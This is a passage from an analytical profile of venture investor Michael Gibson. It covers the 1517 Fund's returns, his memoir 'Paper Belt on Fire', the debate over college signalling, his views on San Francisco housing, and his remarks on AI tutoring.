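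The most likely explanation is that Gibson was also counting special purpose vehicles. These are separate pots of money that usually each buy shares in a single company, and their payouts don't count towards the main fund's DPI. Gibson says the firm set them up because its investors wanted to put more money into the best companies as they grew. There are more than 15, according to the website. To close the gap, they would have had to return about $120 million by late 2022. That is possible, particularly if some of them held Luminar, but neither partner has said so in their published accounts.

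Or the firm may have given investors Luminar shares instead of cash, in which case the total would depend on the share price on the day chosen for the calculation. Gibson may also have included unrealized gains. Ten times the size of the first fund is exactly $200 million, and Strachman later said the fund would pass that multiple.

Gibson gave Anderson no breakdown, and there seems to be no published explanation. Until one appears, 4.5 is the better figure for the first fund because it has a standard definition and roughly matches what Strachman says about the two sales.

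### Luck or skill

While Gibson and Strachman were raising the second fund, potential investors kept suggesting that they had got lucky with a couple of companies. Luminar and Loom were already doing well, but only on paper. One investor told them to come back when they had a company on the stock market. Gibson said that when that happened, he would send her the *Wall Street Journal* story with a note saying he no longer needed her money. He sent the note in 2020. He now admits that she had a point about paper gains.

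Strachman says Luminar's listing changed the conversation "from being lucky to being brilliant". The listing showed that one choice the partners had made years earlier had paid off, but it didn't make them any better at choosing companies.

It is hard to tell luck from skill with so few successes. Suppose any start-up at this stage has a 1% chance of becoming worth about $1 billion. A fund that picked 43 of them at random would get three or more such companies, as the first fund did with Luminar, Loom and Lambda, slightly less than 1% of the time. But there are thousands of venture funds, so dozens would do this well by chance, and those are the ones people hear about.

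But the partners had a real advantage in picking founders. They had known Russell since before he became a fellow, and had watched him for two years when other investors were still ignoring people like him. Part of that advantage came from Thiel, who paid for the fellowship that brought such people to them, so it is unclear how well the firm can do as the fellowship years recede.

The partners reply that the later funds will prove them right in time. Strachman points to Xona Space, Stark Therapeutics, Rainmaker and Positron. Rainmaker, which uses drones to seed clouds for rain, has raised $25 million. Positron competes with Nvidia in making chips for inference, which means running AI models after they are trained. It raised $51.6 million in 2025, and Gibson said that year that it was already about to raise more at a very high valuation. He also said that a 2013 Thiel Fellow was on its small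 team, so the old network was still producing investments more than a decade later.

The firm also joined an $8 million round for Astrus, which uses AI to automate chip design. If the second and third funds also produce big winners, luck will be a much weaker explanation. But Lambda, Positron and Astrus all depend on continued heavy spending on AI hardware, so they could easily succeed or fail together. Success at Rainmaker or Xona would be better evidence that Gibson and Strachman can spot founders, because neither company's sales depend on demand for AI chips.

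## Author and commentator, 2022 to 2026

Gibson had always wanted to be a writer, and on 29 November 2022 Encounter Books, a conservative publisher, published his memoir, *Paper Belt on Fire*. He told Anderson that the big publishing houses had turned it down. By his count, a third of the rejections were over his work for Thiel, another third came from editors who had studied English at Yale and thought college was terrific, and the rest came from editors who asked who he was to tell a story. These fractions are probably approximate. Some editors suggested he write a policy argument instead, but he wanted to tell stories, as Tom Wolfe had.

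In mid-2025 Jim O'Shaughnessy said on his podcast that his company, which owns the publisher Infinite Books, was reissuing the memoir. He gave no date, and it is unclear whether Gibson has revised the text.

### Memoir and manifesto

The memoir half of the book covers the fellowship and the fund, and Gibson tells much of it as a series of fights. According to Astral Codex Ten, MIT banned him because he turned up so often to persuade its students to leave. On 31 October 2017, the 500th anniversary of Luther's protest, he nailed his own theses against formal education to the doors of administration buildings at leading colleges, on scrolls that were seven feet long because the printer had misunderstood the order.

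Some of the fights were with other investors. In a chapter called "The Cram-Down", Gibson describes how later investors can squeeze out the people who backed a company first. He accuses Sequoia Capital, a much larger venture firm, of persuading one founder to push 1517 out after the company succeeded. He says he could do nothing about it, because suing a founder would ruin an investor's reputation. This is only Gibson's account, but Arnold Kling, who reviewed the book for Econlib, wrote that something similar had happened to him as an investor, and that he had thought he was "uniquely inept" until he read the chapter.

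The manifesto begins in the prologue with four claims, which Kling quotes. Gibson says that science and know-how produce almost everything good, that their progress has stalled, and that the failure of American education, from kindergarten to Harvard, is an example. Last, he says that civilisation depends on replacing or reforming its corrupted institutions.

Other writers had already argued that progress has slowed, but Robert Bellafiore, in National Review's *Venture Capital Turns on the Elites* (2022), thought Gibson was most original in explaining how mediocre people came to be in charge. In Gibson's account, talented people rose to the top and then became mediocre. With few new inventions to threaten them, their institutions grew lazy and used their money to keep newcomers out, which made new inventions even rarer. Gibson argues that only competition from new entrants can break the cycle.

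Gibson supports this with Cardwell's Law, the historian Donald Cardwell's observation that no country leads in technology for long. The lead passed from Italy to Spain and Holland, then to Britain and Germany, and then to the United States. The pattern is real, but it doesn't show that self-protecting institutions caused each decline, because wars, or neighbours catching up by copying, would produce the same sequence.

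### "The Invisible College"

The book ends with a long coda called "The Invisible College", which Anderson described as almost a book within the book. It surveys unsolved problems in energy, transport, health, education, fresh water, crop yields, clean air and "human flourishing", and lists teams working on them, from obscure start-ups to groups inside large corporations.

Gibson wrote it because he couldn't find such a list. He told Anderson that he wanted to reverse the usual order, in which students learn Newton before Einstein and see the edge of a subject only in their thirties. A twelve-year-old could first pick a problem in fusion or geothermal power, then work out what they needed to learn to solve it.

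This might well help with motivation, since people learn faster when they know what the knowledge is for, but it doesn't reduce how much they have to learn. Anyone who sets out to build a fusion reactor still has to learn plasma physics, and Gibson accepts that the learning comes afterwards. AIER, a free-market research institute, reports a version of the idea for universities, in which each department would publish the top five unsolved problems in its field and free its staff to work on them. Gibson doubts that departments will do this.

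A survey like this dates quickly. Six days after the book came out, scientists at the National Ignition Facility in California got more energy from a fusion reaction than their lasers had delivered to the fuel. The coda also mentions supersonic aircraft, and in January 2025 the American company Boom flew a test jet faster than sound.

In the coda, Gibson also attacks Stoicism, the ancient philosophy of accepting what one can't control, which is popular in Silicon Valley. Steve Fuller, a professor at the University of Warwick, discusses the attack in RealClearBooks' *The Dropout Innovators*. Gibson thinks it is irrational to take no for an answer, whether from nature or from a university. This fits his 2020 claim to City Journal, which he admitted was extreme, that insufficient knowledge causes all tragedies, even natural disasters.

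### What employers pay for

American college graduates earn more than people who stopped at high school. Gibson sides with Bryan Caplan, an economist at George Mason University, who thinks employers pay graduates more mostly because of what a degree reveals about them, and less because of the skills college teaches, which is the usual explanation. Gibson told Anderson that graduates have shown that they are intelligent and that they will take on a four-year project, accept assignments and finish them. The lessons themselves may matter little, and Gibson gave the example of his own French, which he said is terrible even though he studied it for years.

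His main evidence is the sheepskin effect, the jump in pay that comes with finishing a degree. If employers were paying for skills, each year of college should add roughly a quarter of the total gain. Gibson said the final year is worth three times as much as the other three combined. If a degree added $24,000 to a salary, a student who left after three years would gain about $18,000 under the skills explanation, but $6,000 by Gibson's figure.

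Caplan's own figure is a little lower. In a 2018 article for the *Atlantic*, he wrote that in the average study the final year brings more than twice the gain of the first three combined. That would leave the student in this example with at most $8,000. In his book *The Case Against Education*, published the same year, he guessed that signalling, as economists call this use of a degree, explains about 80 per cent of the financial reward for schooling.

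Gibson also offered a thought experiment in which a student is hit by a car on the way to the last exam and never graduates. The student knows as much as any classmate, yet Gibson is sure that employers would pay them much less. But the pay figures don't come from students like this one. Most people who leave college early leave because they are failing, short of money or unhappy, and some of those problems would have lowered their pay anyway. The sheepskin effect is therefore better evidence that graduates differ from dropouts than that college teaches little.

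The economists Damon Clark and Paco Martorell studied a real case close to Gibson's in *The Signaling Value of a High School Diploma* (2014). They compared workers who had barely passed the exams required for a high school diploma with workers who had barely failed them. The two groups knew almost the same amount, but more of the first group had the diploma. Clark and Martorell found little evidence that the diploma raised pay. This is the opposite of what Gibson would predict, though college degrees may work differently.

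There is also direct evidence that schooling raises skills. In *The Effect of Schooling on Cognitive Skills* (2015), Magnus Carlsson and three fellow economists compared Swedish 18-year-olds who had spent different numbers of days in school because they took the army's tests on more or less random dates. Ten extra school days raised scores on tests of vocabulary and technical understanding by about 1 per cent of a standard deviation, while extra days out of school had almost no effect. Over a school year of 180 days, the gain comes to nearly a fifth of a standard deviation. Scores on logic and spatial tests did not rise with schooling.

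Evidence from whole countries is harder to interpret. In *SoHo Forum debate*, Jake Seliger reports that the economist Edward Glaeser cited research on national incomes since 1960 when he debated Caplan. Education seemed to explain later growth in that research, but not the reverse. If degrees were only signals, more of them would help individuals get ahead of each other without making the country richer. Seliger didn't catch the researchers' names, so the claim is hard to check.

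The evidence about college itself is less favourable. Richard Vedder, an economist who has long criticised university spending, cites a 2011 study by the sociologists Richard Arum and Josipa Roksa, which found that final-year students write and reason only slightly better than first-years. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson writes in *Review of Bryan Caplan’s The Case Against Education* that former students thank him for helping their careers, but when he asks how, they often say his course helped them impress recruiters.

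### Replacing the degree

Almost ten years before the book, Gibson was attacking the way colleges measure learning. His essay "Tear Down the Clock Tower!" appeared in April 2013 in Reason's *Where Higher Education Went Wrong*, a forum of short pieces by critics of universities. He argued that medieval universities used bells to coordinate lectures, and that time then became a stand-in for knowledge. Colleges still measure credits in hours per week and degrees in years. He predicted that as skill becomes easier to measure directly, the clock tower will look as absurd as smoking on an aeroplane.

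In the same essay he wrote that students pay more than four times what their parents paid, after inflation. That figure looks too high. In a piece for the forum, Vedder wrote that Northwestern's list price had quadrupled since 1958, a period longer than most generations, and that Ohio University's had tripled since 1965. Many students also pay less than the list price.

By 2022 Gibson was suggesting replacements, including apprenticeships like those that had impressed him on a visit to Switzerland. He said about 70 per cent of Swiss teenagers enter them, in everything from shops to banks, and complained that Americans treat anyone who prefers to become an electrician as a dunce. He told Anderson he didn't know how far the Swiss government was involved. Federal law governs the system and the cantons supervise it. The government's large role is awkward for Gibson, whom Johnathan Bi describes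 as an anarchist.

He also suggested a public record of work. He said programmers can post code on the website GitHub under a false name and still get hired because other programmers have rated it highly. GitHub's stars are more like bookmarks than ratings, and they reflect popularity as well as quality. The real advantage is that employers can read the code themselves.

The 2025 podcast with O'Shaughnessy also included a proposal for an independent body that would certify what people know, whether or not they had studied at a university. The machine-made transcript attributes the proposal to O'Shaughnessy, but it is more likely Gibson's, because the next words are "I think that's a great idea", followed by a remark about O'Shaughnessy's own plans.

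Critics tell Gibson that all this suits only exceptional people, and that he is talking about the NBA or the Olympics. Bill Gates apparently told him at a party that society can't fully share the gains from science with everyone and also give a select few the freedom to innovate. Gibson replied, in Fuller's summary, that universities create much of this trade-off by controlling who has permission to think. He told Anderson that his answer for ordinary workers was a "network of authentication", in which someone gets a first job and the employer then recommends them for the next one.

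That leaves out how they get the first job. Scott Alexander, who writes Astral Codex Ten, explains that this is the hard part because most people without degrees couldn't get into college, couldn't afford it or didn't finish. Employers will assume the same of a bright, hard-working student who skips college on principle. The Thiel Fellowship solved this for its fellows because winning it was itself impressive, but there is no such prize for a future budget analyst.

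Public records would help programmers more than budget analysts, whose best work is usually confidential. An independent exam would reach more people, but it would only test knowledge. If Gibson is right that employers pay graduates for sticking at something for four years, they will still want proof of that persistence. Apprenticeships are his best suggestion, because they take years to complete and also teach a trade.

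Zachary Gochenour, a researcher for Caplan's book, pointed out a larger difficulty in the 2013 forum. Cheap online courses would ruin colleges if they mainly taught skills, but colleges are fairly safe if degrees are mainly signals, because employers would take an unusual alternative as a sign that a person doesn't like to conform. Gibson believes both that degrees are largely signals and that colleges will collapse. For both to be true, employers would first have to start trusting some other signal.

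### Reviews

Most of the reviews appeared in conservative or free-market publications, where Gibson could expect a friendly reading. Kling liked the mixture of memoir and manifesto, but thought that without Gibson's record as an investor the manifesto "might seem deluded and grandiose". He thought the chapter on spotting talent, in which Gibson gives founders' resourcefulness more weight than their test scores, was at least as good as *Talent*, Tyler Cowen and Daniel Gross's book on the same subject. His one doubt was whether Gibson was still enthusiastic about running a fund. Fuller called the book the most sophisticated and sympathetic account of Thiel's thinking yet in print.

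1517 had been investing in scientists with doctorates since 2018, but some of the praise was based on the mistaken belief that it backed only people without degrees. Bellafiore wrote this, and AIER said much the same.

Alexander enjoyed the book and was its most searching critic. He agreed that Gibson had proved his opponents wrong, but thought the point was obvious and that Gibson had no answer for the other 99.9 per cent of students. Alexander tried to supply one, arguing that if people can found a billion-dollar company without a degree, they can surely manage an office without one. He thought that until Gibson explained how they could do this without looking like failures, his attacks on education would feel like "potshots", and the Paper Belt was "at best barely smoldering".

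The Russell Kirk Center, a conservative institute, published a less friendly review of Gibson's book. Encounter had advertised the memoir as the story of a team that "threw educational authorities into a panic". The reviewer saw little evidence of panic at Harvard, Yale or Ohio State, and called many of the book's claims "intriguing but impressionistic". The reviewer also thought the country's problems were moral and intellectual, and that paying people to drop out wouldn't cure them. The point about panic is fair, since Gibson himself said in 2022 that the idea of skipping college no longer shocked people, which suggests that universities had got used to him.

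Lucy Haire reviewed Gibson's book in June 2023 for the Higher Education Policy Institute, a British think tank. She began by urging people who work in universities not to dismiss criticism like his too quickly.

### San Francisco and the pandemic

Gibson's best-known article is probably "America's Havana", from the Spring 2020 issue of City Journal, the conservative Manhattan Institute's magazine. It explains why he left San Francisco for Los Angeles that January, after ten years. In an interview about the article with City Journal (2020), he said San Francisco and Havana had both stopped changing. The San Francisco streets in *Bullitt*, Steve McQueen's 1968 film, still look the same because nearly four-fifths of the city bans buildings taller than four storeys.

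He thought residents were wrong to blame technology companies for high rents. More people with more money had arrived, and the rules had kept the number of homes almost fixed. One man who wanted to build four units in the Bernal Heights district started in 1978, spent $2 million and got approval about forty years later. Gibson said that Apple and Google started in garages, and that "if the garage costs a million bucks", nobody can start a company in it. Fewer and fewer of the founders he backed were living in the Bay Area.

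Most economists would accept his argument about housing supply. His political explanations are weaker. He said Chesa Boudin, a left-wing district attorney, won in 2019 because two more moderate candidates split the vote. San Francisco's ranked-choice voting makes vote-splitting much less likely because it transfers votes from eliminated candidates. He also expected technology companies to leave. Many let their staff work elsewhere after 2020, but OpenAI and Anthropic, two of the leading AI companies, have their headquarters in the city.

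In a second interview with City Journal that year, he said the pandemic had exposed "the feeble state of our science". He blamed slow and unreliable health agencies and the "cultured class" who run institutions, and said treatments and vaccines were arriving far too late. Regulators approved the first Covid vaccines that December, less than a year after scientists published the virus's genome, which was faster than for any previous vaccine against a new disease. Gibson could reply that this happened because governments removed the usual obstacles, as he wants them to do elsewhere.

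Encounter Books says he has also written about technology for *National Review* and the *Atlantic*, but gives no titles. *Reason* lists only the clock tower essay.

### Artificial intelligence

OpenAI released ChatGPT the day after *Paper Belt on Fire* came out. A chatbot can now write the plain-language list of unsolved problems that Gibson couldn't find.

He made his clearest public remarks on AI in the 2025 podcast. He told O'Shaughnessy that young people who used AI as a tutor were already reaching the frontier of a field much sooner, and tackling problems in hardware and materials that had once been too hard for them. He predicted that people would have doctoral-level knowledge "authenticated in some other way" than by a university.

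Gibson's impression carries some weight because he meets many ambitious young people, but he gave no figures, and there may be other causes. Earlier in the conversation, Strachman had given a different reason why founders in difficult technical fields were getting younger. They had watched people like Buterin and Field build companies at 20, and could copy them. One of the guests, almost certainly Gibson, also said that shops had one or two books about start-ups when the fellowship began and now had a hundred.

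Gibson doesn't appear to have taken a public position on the dangers of AI, how governments should regulate it, or whether companies should slow its development. His complaints about housing rules and health agencies are only weak evidence that he would oppose new restrictions, because people who share those complaints disagree widely about AI. He has a financial interest in these questions, because 1517 has invested in AI companies such as Lambda and Positron.
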